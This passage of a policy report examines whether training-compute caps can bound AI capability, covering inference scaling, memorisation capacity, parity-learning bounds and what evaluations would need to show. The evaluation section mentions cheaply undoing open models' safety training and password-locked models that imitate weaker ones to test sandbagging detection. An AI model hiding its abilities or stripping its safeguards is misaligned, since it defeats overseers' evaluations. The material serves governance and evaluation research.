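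Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared several methods of using compute at inference on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. The best method depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute available, but the best achievable score rose steadily with the inference budget.

### Repeated sampling

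If a model succeeds on one attempt with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is the pass@k formula from the previous section. A model that is right one time in a hundred (p = 0.01) has about a 63 per cent chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts, because (0.99)^100 is about 0.37.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
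|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts. That is 300 attempts if p is one in a hundred and 3 million if p is one in a million. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

How much repeated sampling helps depends on how a model's chance of success varies across problems, not just on its average. Suppose a model scores 1 per cent on a test. If it has a 1 per cent chance of solving each problem, a hundred attempts at each raise its score to 63 per cent. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its score stays at 1 per cent. Real tests contain a mixture, so scores usually rise with the number of attempts and then level off near the share of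 problems that the model has a non-negligible chance of solving.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Picking one of the hundred attempts at random gives a 1 per cent chance of success, exactly as before. A majority vote doesn't help if the right answer comes up 1 per cent of the time and a particular wrong one 30 per cent of the time. An imperfect checker helps up to a point. If it accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, then with p = 0.01 the share of accepted answers that are right is

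0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17 per cent.

More samples cannot raise this figure. They only produce more accepted answers, of which five in six are wrong.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) discuss results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs. Its success rate was still rising at the largest number of samples when it could submit every sample, but levelled off when it could submit only ten chosen by a filter. Villalobos and Atkinson expect easy, reliable checking to be rare outside formal systems, but name hacking as an important possible exception. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked, so hacking may be among the tasks where a small model gains most from many attempts.

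### Exchange rates from Hex to language models

Researchers first measured how much inference compute can replace training compute on a board game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and varied the size of the search before each move from 1 to 512 positions. On the largest board, a network with a tenth of the training compute played equally well when it had about fifteen times the search. Jones was surprised that so little extra search could replace training, but suggests this is because search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

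Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as search increased, so more search eventually added little. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment and found that the amount of search needed to replace a given amount of training also depended on the standard of play. Among weak players, increasing search about 40-fold improved play as much as increasing training tenfold. Close to perfect play, search and training were no longer interchangeable, and larger networks could not reach that level without more search.

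For language models, they estimated exchange rates from several techniques. The last column below applies their estimates to MIRI's proposed cap.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved | A 10^24 FLOP model could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100× | 10× | 10^25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000× | 100× | 10^26 |
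| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000× | 1,000 to 10,000× | 10^27 to 10^28 |

The estimates do not cover tasks that need specific facts. They date from 2023, and their baseline is models like GPT-4, which answered with little or no reasoning. Current reasoning models already use part of this gain, so adding all of it to their scores would count that part twice. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in the bottom row, which they estimated by extending a fitted curve to twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, scores levelled off even when every attempt counted.

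### A small model against one fourteen times its size

Snell and colleagues tested the exchange directly. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, and gave both the same total compute for training and use. If the small model has N parameters, sees D tokens in training and would normally generate R × D tokens in use, its compute is 6ND + 2NRD. The large model, trained on the same text, takes 14 times as much for both. Leaving the small model's training unchanged and spending the whole difference on inference multiplies its inference compute by m, where

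6ND + 2NRD·m = 14 × (6ND + 2NRD),

m = 14 + 39/R.

| Tokens generated per training token (R) | Extra inference for the small model (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

A lightly used model can therefore spend much more compute on each question. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and on some harder ones when R was low. The large model did better on the hardest questions and, under heavy use, on more of the harder ones. Extra inference helped the small model very little on the hardest questions, where its single-attempt success rate was lowest.

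The set-up favoured the small model in some ways. The large model answered each question only once, with no extra inference. It was also trained on no more text than the small one, so it was probably not the best model for its training budget. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 samples per question to sort the questions by difficulty, and did not count the compute this took. However, the methods for using extra inference compute were early ones, and they expected better ones to follow.

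*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) claims that a model with 1 billion parameters and well-chosen search can beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The search uses a second model to score each step, so a fair comparison has to include that model's compute. Small models have also improved more in school mathematics than in other areas.

A company that wants the cheapest service should compare total compute, as Snell and colleagues did. For a government that caps training compute, the results on the hardest questions matter most, because a user under the cap may spend far more than 258 times the usual inference on one important question. Those results suggest a limit for the model and methods tested, though a method that raised the success rate from almost zero to one in a thousand would make sampling useful again.

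### Testing the MIRI fellow's analysis

Ruiloba Portilla, who worked as a fellow with MIRI's governance team, asked in August 2026 whether inference undermines the team's thresholds. He collected public results on four tests: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and a test of reasoning over long texts. He sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

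He reports that models with more training compute scored higher at any number of inference tokens. In every half-year period, scores levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens. He also found that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude).

The last figure doesn't match his own data. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained on about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained on about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. He also counts tokens instead of FLOP, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups had compute-optimal sizes, the models with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third of the parameters and would use only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. Replacing training compute with inference would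 then take considerably less inference compute than he suggests. However, one crossing point on one test is not enough to establish the rate, and he had to rely on estimated training budgets for most closed models.

The plateaus are also less informative than they look. Each token band contains different models, so no curve tracks a single model, and a model may write more because it is struggling. Bands with many models will tend to have a higher top-ten average than bands with few, and some cells in the comparison over time hold as few as four results, so their "top ten" average includes every result. If the highest token bands contain few models, their averages will look flat or falling even if every model improves with more tokens. The tests also have a maximum score, which flattens any curve that gets near it.

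The range of token counts is also narrow. His figures appear to be totals for a whole test, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is at most about 8,000 per question. He acknowledges that he does not cover repeated sampling.

His finding that training compute helps at any number of tokens is more convincing, but newer models often combine larger budgets with better methods, and his data cannot separate their effects. The cleanest comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out on the same day. The larger one used nine times the training compute and scored higher on every test he plots. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Each of these rates comes from only two points, one at low reasoning effort and one at high.

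### Giving the same model up to 100 million tokens

A stronger way to look for plateaus is to raise a single model's budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between ten and a thousand times the usual token budgets. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when a run got too long for the model to read at once, the earlier part was replaced with a summary. The researchers also used results from two hacking tests, one with ten models and the other with five.

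| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, points | Where the curves levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Within the usual budget, for all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | Not reached by any model |
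| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Reached by the two oldest models; later ones mostly still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Mostly between the usual budget and the maximum |
| Hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | Not reached by any of ten models |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | – | 100 million | – | Reached by two of five models |

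Some curves are classed as "still rising" on little evidence. A curve counts as level if its score rises by less than 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of tokens, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. Each model made 430 attempts at TerminalBench tasks under each set of conditions, so two late successes are enough to class a curve as still rising. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, and the average gain on it varied greatly between models.

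The hacking results are firmer. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work, reports that about 8 per cent of its hacking exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Humanity's Last Exam is one of Ruiloba Portilla's four tests, so it allows a direct check on his work. None of the six models levelled off within 64,000 tokens per question. Most did so before 5 million, partly because McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a judge model found three answers in a row equivalent. Without feedback, 98 per cent of runs on this test ended that way, long before the models ran out of tokens.

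When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of questions on Humanity's Last Exam with at least one right answer rose from 42 to 61 per cent. The plateau was therefore a limit of the single long attempt, not of the model. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 63 to 65 per cent, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

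Much of this gain depends on recognising the right answer. The researchers gave a model credit if any of its answers was correct, even when it wasn't told which one. On most tests, counting only its last answer lowered the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, larger budgets added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it wasn't. Nobody can supply such feedback for an open research question, but a programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether an attack succeeded.

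McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since they used one simple set of tools and no elaborate search. They did not vary training compute, so their study can't show how much inference compute would replace a given amount of training compute. But newer models usually reached higher scores with large inference budgets, mainly because they solved harder problems and did so more reliably. This fits the view that better training and more inference work best together.

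AISI also measures the gain by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models on its hacking exercises, raising the inference budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14, with no change in the training budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* notes that such figures can mix two effects. A model may use more tokens on a task than it used to, or it may take on a larger task, which needs more tokens just as it would take a person more hours. Some of AISI's increase is of the second kind, because the model could already do the work but the old limit stopped it before it finished.

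### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Ord argues that extra compute at inference weakens any rule based on training compute. In his example, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained on 10^27 FLOP when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. He thinks the first danger is from people who need top performance on only a few tasks, because they can use far more inference compute on each. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, for example, does not need to serve millions of customers. Inference also spreads easily across many sites, so a government that watches only the largest data centres could miss it.

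His example is optimistic in assuming that four orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that saving three or four orders of magnitude in training would take five or six more in inference, and only for tasks where checking an answer takes little compute. For other tasks, they expected combined techniques to save at most two or three orders of magnitude in training.

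The amount of compute, however, is not an obstacle. Ten thousand times a 1,000-token answer is 10 million tokens. At half their peak speed, the 16 unmonitored H100 chips that MIRI's draft would allow could do the computation for that many tokens with the 91-billion-parameter model in about four minutes. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at a hundredth of that speed the job would take less than seven hours.

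Ruiloba Portilla replies that returns diminish and that larger training budgets still give higher scores at any level of inference, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to match one trained with 10^27. Ord accepts much of this. He writes that current methods often reach a plateau where more compute no longer helps, that models with large training budgets benefit from inference too, and that the most capable models will probably still need a lot of compute. He does not want governments to abandon training thresholds. But he notes that developers keep finding ways to delay the plateaus. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

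The reply works well for a threshold that only selects models for scrutiny, since the largest models would still be the most capable. But under a ban, a permitted model could become dangerous while still being far less capable than a forbidden one. Even on the cautious estimate that inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute, a model trained at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would match one trained on 10^25.

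The price of extra inference is also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls by a factor of about 73 a year, or 27 if an extreme case is left out. Much of that comes from newer and more efficient models, so the cost of running any one model falls more slowly. But a government that sets a cap assuming that nobody can afford a thousandfold increase in inference would have to revisit that assumption often.

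Ord suggests keeping a high threshold for ordinary models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models post-trained to reason at length. He admits this would blur a clear rule. It would also be hard to apply to open models, since a developer could release a base model below the high threshold and leave others to add the reasoning training.

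## Limits that can be proved

Only a mathematical proof could establish an absolute limit. Computer scientists have proved limits on what neural networks can store, learn and compute, but all the proofs depend on assumptions about the method.

A useful limit on training compute needs such assumptions. For any model size, some setting of the parameters gives the best score on a given task, and a developer who happened to start from that setting would need no training. Nobody knows how to find that setting with little compute, but a limit for every possible method would have to cover starting there too. A theorem therefore has to restrict where the developer starts or how training gets its information.

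### How many facts fit in a model

A model with N parameters of 16 bits each cannot hold more than 16N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. It also cannot learn more from its training text than the text contains, which is at most 17 bits per token if the vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product, so for a dense model trained from random parameters, with ND = C/6,

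stored bits ≤ √(16N × 17D) = √(272·C/6) ≈ √(45C).

At 10^24 FLOP this gives 6.7 trillion bits, or about 840 gigabytes. Under these assumptions the compute budget does set an upper limit, however the developer divides it, but the limit is far too high to be of much use.

Real models store less. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people, with attributes such as birth date, university and employer, and trained models on their biographies. They calculated how many bits each model must have stored from the accuracy of its answers. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they had seen each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when they had seen each fact 100 times. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

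Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens. Random text has no patterns, so a model can only predict it by memorising it. The models memorised about 3.6 bits per parameter, and using 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised the figure only slightly. Their capacity table covers models with up to 6.9 million parameters. The figure may not hold for other models, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from the same kind of test on another family of small transformers.

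For the 91-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, these rates give:

| Bits per parameter | Basis | Total bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Random tokens, second family | 73 billion | 9 |
| 2 | Facts about invented people | 182 billion | 23 |
| 3.6 | Random tokens, GPT-style models | 328 billion | 41 |
| 16 | Size of the parameters themselves | 1,456 billion | 182 |

The model therefore can't reproduce all of its training data. At a loss of 1.96 nats, or 2.8 bits, per token, its 1.8 trillion training tokens contain about 5 trillion bits that aren't predictable from a general knowledge of language. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store at most 6 per cent of those bits.

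Useful knowledge takes much less space than long lists of obscure facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would start under MIRI's proposal, has about 9 billion parameters, so it can store about 18 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1,000 billion parameters.

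A model can have room for facts it hasn't learned. One of the invented biographies contains about 48 bits and takes roughly 70 tokens to write out. Filling the 91-billion-parameter model at 1 bit per parameter, with 100 readings of each fact, would take about 13 trillion tokens, seven times as many as its budget allows. Text with more facts per token would reduce the number of tokens needed.

The training recipe also greatly affects how much a model stores. After seeing useful material 100 times, models stored 20 times less of it when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk. Marking the useful documents with a special token, much as a web address might, reduced the shortfall to a factor of two. Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the link between compute and storage. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, such a model used only 8.8 per cent of its parameters for each token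 but stored only 1.3 times less than a dense model of the same total size. It could therefore store almost nine times as much as a dense model that used roughly the same compute per token.

None of these figures limits a model that can look up facts or work out answers. For example, a model that can multiply doesn't need to store the value of 2^100.

### Rules that are expensive to learn

Some rules take almost no space to store but a great many steps to find. The standard example is parity. Each training example is a random string of n bits, and its label records whether the number of ones in k secret positions is odd or even. The learner has to work out which positions determine the label.

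Suppose the secret positions are 2, 5 and 9. A learner that has found 2 and 5 but not 9 predicts the label correctly half the time, no more often than one that has found none of them, so it can't tell from its accuracy that it is getting closer.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain how this leads to a lower bound. In the statistical-query model, the learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the average of some function over all the data, and each answer may be wrong by up to τ. One answer can give information about only around 1/τ² of the possible sets of positions, so a learner that asks T questions must satisfy

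T/τ² ≥ c·n^k,

where c is a constant. The random error in an average over B examples is about 1/√B, so T/τ² is roughly T × B, the total number of examples processed. Larger batches therefore don't get around the bound.

The theorem assumes uniformly random inputs, a random secret set and a learner that gets only noisy averages. Ordinary neural-network training usually meets the last condition, because it adjusts the parameters using gradients averaged over a batch. In experiments with up to 30 bits and 4 secret positions, Barak and colleagues found that many kinds of network, including a simple transformer, learned parity in roughly the number of steps the bound suggests. Accuracy typically stayed near 50 per cent for most of the run and then jumped, although the parameters had been moving steadily towards the answer.

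With 1,000 bits and 16 secret positions, there are about 4 × 10^34 possible sets. Even at one operation per set, testing them all would take about 40 billion times MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations. Yet a laptop can solve the problem in seconds with Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving several equations at once. Each example gives one equation about which positions count, and slightly more than 1,000 examples are enough to find all 16.

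| Method, for 1,000 bits and 16 secret positions | Approximate work |
|---|---|
| Testing every set of positions | 4 × 10^34 sets |
| Gaussian elimination | 10^9 operations |
| Finding one pair at a time, with labels for the intermediate steps | 8 million pairs |

The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because it uses individual examples rather than averages, but it fails when some labels are wrong. Researchers believe that every method needs about n^k steps in that case, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Nobody has proved this, though some cryptographic schemes rely on it. Even gradient descent can learn parity quickly if the gradients are accurate enough and the network has a very particular design.

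The last row of the table assumes that somebody has labelled the steps. A trainer who knows the 16 positions can give the learner the parity of each pair, then of each group of four, and so on, which makes 15 small problems. In each one, the learner only has to search about half a million pairs of values for the right one.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer trained on such steps can learn parity in a single update. They also proved that, without the steps, no method can learn it from a polynomial number of approximate gradients (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of n) when k is a fixed share of n. This impossibility proof assumes that the gradients contain tiny errors chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. The single-update result assumes a simplified transformer with a built-in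 component for combining two bits, and training that supplies the correct earlier steps each time.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) had proved a much broader result for recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time. If the training data include enough intermediate steps, a sufficiently wide network can learn any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Without those steps, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these problems, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They also cite an experiment in which writing out the intermediate calculations raised a model's accuracy at eight-digit addition from about 35 per cent to over 99 per cent.

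These results don't contradict each other, because someone has to know the steps before they can supply them. But developers can often get worked solutions from people or from stronger models. For problems of this kind, the training compute a developer needs depends mostly on which of the steps the data include.

### What a transformer can compute before it answers

Parity is hard to learn but easy to compute. Other problems are hard for a transformer to compute even with ideal parameters, if it has to answer immediately. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more work to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

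Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, in which each component checks whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most computer scientists believe, no transformer of this kind can solve every system of linear equations exactly.

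The theorem applies only to long enough inputs, and a transformer may well solve all the short cases. It also stops applying once the model can generate intermediate tokens and read them back. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for an input of n tokens.

| Reasoning tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve | Example |
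|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Counting and comparing |
| About log n | At most problems that need very little memory (class L) | No known problem that benefits |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and possibly more | Following a ball under five cups through n swaps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Solving linear equations |

Writing helps in the cups example because a model that notes the ball's position after each swap only has to deal with one swap at a time. Without notes, it has to combine all the swaps in a fixed number of layers.

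To prove what transformers can do with these extra tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal assumed small changes to the standard architecture and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. They proved that suitable parameters exist but didn't show that training would find them. The upper limits in the table don't depend on the architectural changes, but the claims that one class is larger than another again rely on unproved conjectures.

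These theorems don't depend on training compute. A transformer trained with 10^28 FLOP that answers immediately faces the same restriction as one trained with 10^22. Running the smaller model with enough reasoning tokens can remove the restriction, which may partly explain the measured gains from inference compute.

### Tasks too rare for a small model to learn

Inference compute can't make up for everything a small model has failed to learn. Ruiloba Portilla cites *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) for a critical size below which models cannot learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data. The paper starts from the parameter penalty in the additive loss formula, which remains even with unlimited text. To find out which tasks a small model misses, it analyses a simple linear network that learns several tasks at once.

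In the theorem, a network of width N has room for N features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. The best network keeps the N features with the highest utilities. It therefore includes no features for a rare task until it is wide enough to hold all the features of common tasks that have higher utility.

Suppose one task makes up 99 per cent of the data and its features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up 1 per cent and needs one feature of strength 1, so that feature has a utility of 0.01. The ninth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.99/81 ≈ 0.012 and the tenth 0.99/100 = 0.0099. A network of width 9 therefore doesn't keep the rare feature however long it trains, but a network of width 10 does. If the developer raises the rare task's share to 4 per cent, a width of 5 is enough.

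Even a network of width 1 could do the rare task if it trained on nothing else. In a mixture, it learns a little from each rare example, but updates from the common task then overwrite what it learned. Wider networks keep more of it until the next rare example.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. The models were trained on at most 210 billion tokens, so the claim about unlimited data depends on the loss formula and the theorem. The theorem assumes a linear network and tasks that share no features.

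The critical size therefore depends on the data mixture. Huang and colleagues suggest that increasing a task's frequency may be more efficient than enlarging the model, and they note that post-training can teach small models tasks they missed in pretraining. A small model may be unlikely to pick up a dangerous skill by accident if the skill is rare in ordinary text, but that offers little protection against a developer who deliberately collects examples of the skill and trains on them.

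### The distance to dangerous abilities

The theorems cover random strings, invented facts and exact answers to arbitrarily long problems. Governments that cap training compute worry about abilities such as finding security holes in software, which nobody has defined precisely enough for a proof. Even a proof that no small model can find every security hole would not rule out a small model that finds some, and one weakness in one important program may be enough for an attacker.

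Even with a good definition, the hardest part would be proving the limit. Computer scientists have not even proved that the simple circuits in TC⁰ cannot solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Merrill and Sabharwal have to assume this for some of their examples. Proving that nobody can train a dangerous hacking model on 10^22 FLOP would require ruling out every shortcut that might do for hacking what Gaussian elimination does for parity.

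## What evaluations would have to show before a budget could be trusted as a limit

Since nobody can prove that a small training budget rules out a dangerous model, a government that wants to rely on such a budget has to test real models. It could begin by writing down a claim that a test might refute:

Evaluations would have to show that no model made with at most C FLOP, counted in a stated way, scores above S on task T with inference budget I before date X.

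For example, C might be 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and post-training, I might be 100 million tokens per attempt, and T might be a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, with S set at 10 per cent and X at 1 January 2028. One eligible model that scores 11 per cent in 2027 would refute the claim. The date applies to when a model achieves the score, not when it was trained, so a high score from an older model would count too.

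Supporting the claim takes much more work than refuting it. Evaluators can only test existing models with methods they know, while the claim covers every model and method developed before the date. Low scores on today's models are good evidence for the claim only if six conditions hold.

### Elicitation is near its maximum

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Evaluators can call a score the model's maximum only after more tokens, better tools and further fine-tuning have stopped raising it.

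Before testing a model on dangerous tasks, evaluators have to undo its training to refuse, because a model that declines to write an attack scores zero even if it could have written one. This is cheap when the parameters are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of compute.

A little fine-tuning can also raise the score a lot on many other tasks. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) compared pretrained models with the same models after full fine-tuning, then measured how much of the difference in score could be recovered by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training between 10 and 100 parameters recovered up to half of it, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent.

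Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. Training only 100 parameters could raise it to 50 per cent, and training 10,000 could raise it to 77 per cent. At 16 bits each, 10,000 parameters take up 20 kilobytes, about as much as ten pages of text, so most of the ability was probably in the model already.

The share of full fine-tuning performance recovered rises along an S-shaped curve as more parameters are trained. This held across model families and sizes, including reasoning models. Evaluators could plot the curve for a dangerous task and check that they have reached its flat part. But the curve flattens at the score from full fine-tuning on one set of examples, and a better set might give a higher score.

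*Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning*, a post on LessWrong, raises a problem for evaluations in general. Results after fine-tuning can depend on the format of the examples, such as whether a chess game appears in standard notation or as moves in a dialogue. An evaluation team has time to try only a few formats, while users of an open model will try many more and could find one that works much better.

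*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information from a single example can produce a large part of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability. The paper uses the amount of general information learned during training to distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. A limit has to cover both, since a developer under the cap can teach the model anything that fits in the remaining budget. Still, a large gain from very little information would indicate that the evaluators' earlier score was far too low.

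Evaluators can also check their methods on models whose abilities they know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluation team should be able to recover the hidden score without the password. A team that gets only 40 per cent from a model that scores 70 per cent with the password has reason to doubt its results on ordinary models too. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation techniques on such models in *The Elicitation Game*. They point out that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in ordinary models long after release.

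For hacking, the condition doesn't hold today, because none of the ten models in AISI's exercises had stopped improving by 50 million tokens. Even if one model does level off, newer models may not level off at the same point. On most of his tests, Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models kept improving up to larger numbers of tokens than older ones did.

### The best recipes are in the sample

Suppose evaluators draw n models at random from all those made with at most C FLOP, and none exceeds S. If the true share of models above S is q, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − q)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

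(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − q) ≈ −3, and for small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so

q ≈ 3/n.

The costs in the table come from Heim and Koessler, who estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million. They call the price behind that estimate rather optimistic, and the estimate excludes staff and experiments.

| Models tested, none above S | Upper bound on share above S | Training cost at 10^22 FLOP each | Training cost at 10^24 FLOP each |
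|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $0.2 million | $21 million |
| 300 | 1% | $2.1 million | $210 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $21 million | $2.1 billion |

A bound of 1 per cent is weak support for a ban, because if developers made 10,000 models a year under the cap, up to 100 of them could exceed S.

Real collections of models are also less informative than their size suggests, because the draws aren't independent. If people fine-tuned 300 models from ten base models, the sample contains at most ten ways of pretraining. With n = 10, the exact bound on the share of better pretraining recipes is 26 per cent.

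More importantly, the developers a government worries about don't draw models at random. A team that wants to exceed S can train many variants and keep the best. If 1 per cent of models exceed S, a team that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of producing one. A skilled team has a better chance still, because it knows which changes tend to help and can train on the task itself. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to its models, because they come from a different population than the randomly drawn ones. Benchmaxx, which beat the next best model with the same base by 47 points on BBH, is probably an example of such a model.

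A contest would be a fairer test. The organisers would fix C, offer a large prize to anyone who exceeds S, and see whether anyone does. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors cut the training time more than 22-fold. But a public contest to build the best small hacking model would be reckless, so the organisers would have to choose a harmless task that needs similar skills or keep the contest secret. The best existing evidence is the ceilings that Zhang and colleagues fitted, but they used models that people happened to publish and deliberately left out the top 2 per cent.

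The same formula applies to repeated attempts by one model. If a model fails a task n times, its success rate could be as high as 3/n, and at that rate another n attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. So 300 failures in testing don't rule out success for a user who also makes 300 attempts. To keep that user's chance below 5 per cent, evaluators would need to see about 60 failures for every attempt the user can make.

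### The limit holds on later models

Testing this condition means publishing a limit, leaving it unchanged and seeing whether later models exceed it. In the best study of this kind, by Zhang and colleagues, the ceilings on four of six tests held up well for about a year, but the ceiling on competition mathematics did not.

A government can allow for progress by setting the cap below the budget at which it expects danger. If today's methods need 10^25 FLOP to reach S, a cap of 10^24 leaves a tenfold margin. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about this size for future improvements in post-training. If the compute needed to reach S falls by a factor of g each year, a margin of M lasts until g^t = M, so

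t = ln M / ln g.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts | Thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16× | 10 months | 20 months | 2.5 years |

The rates are close to the published estimates for pretraining alone (3×), for leading models with all their improvements (6×) and, at the low end, for developers catching up with an earlier leader (16×).

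The margin starts shrinking when evaluators collect their data. If testing takes six months and legislation another year, a tenfold margin runs out at either of the two faster rates before the law takes effect. At threefold progress a year, it lasts about seven months after the law takes effect.

A single invention can use up the margin even faster. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve gradually, without letting models skip several generations of scaling. The roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models, which arrived late that year, is compatible with that, but it would have used up their whole buffer at once.

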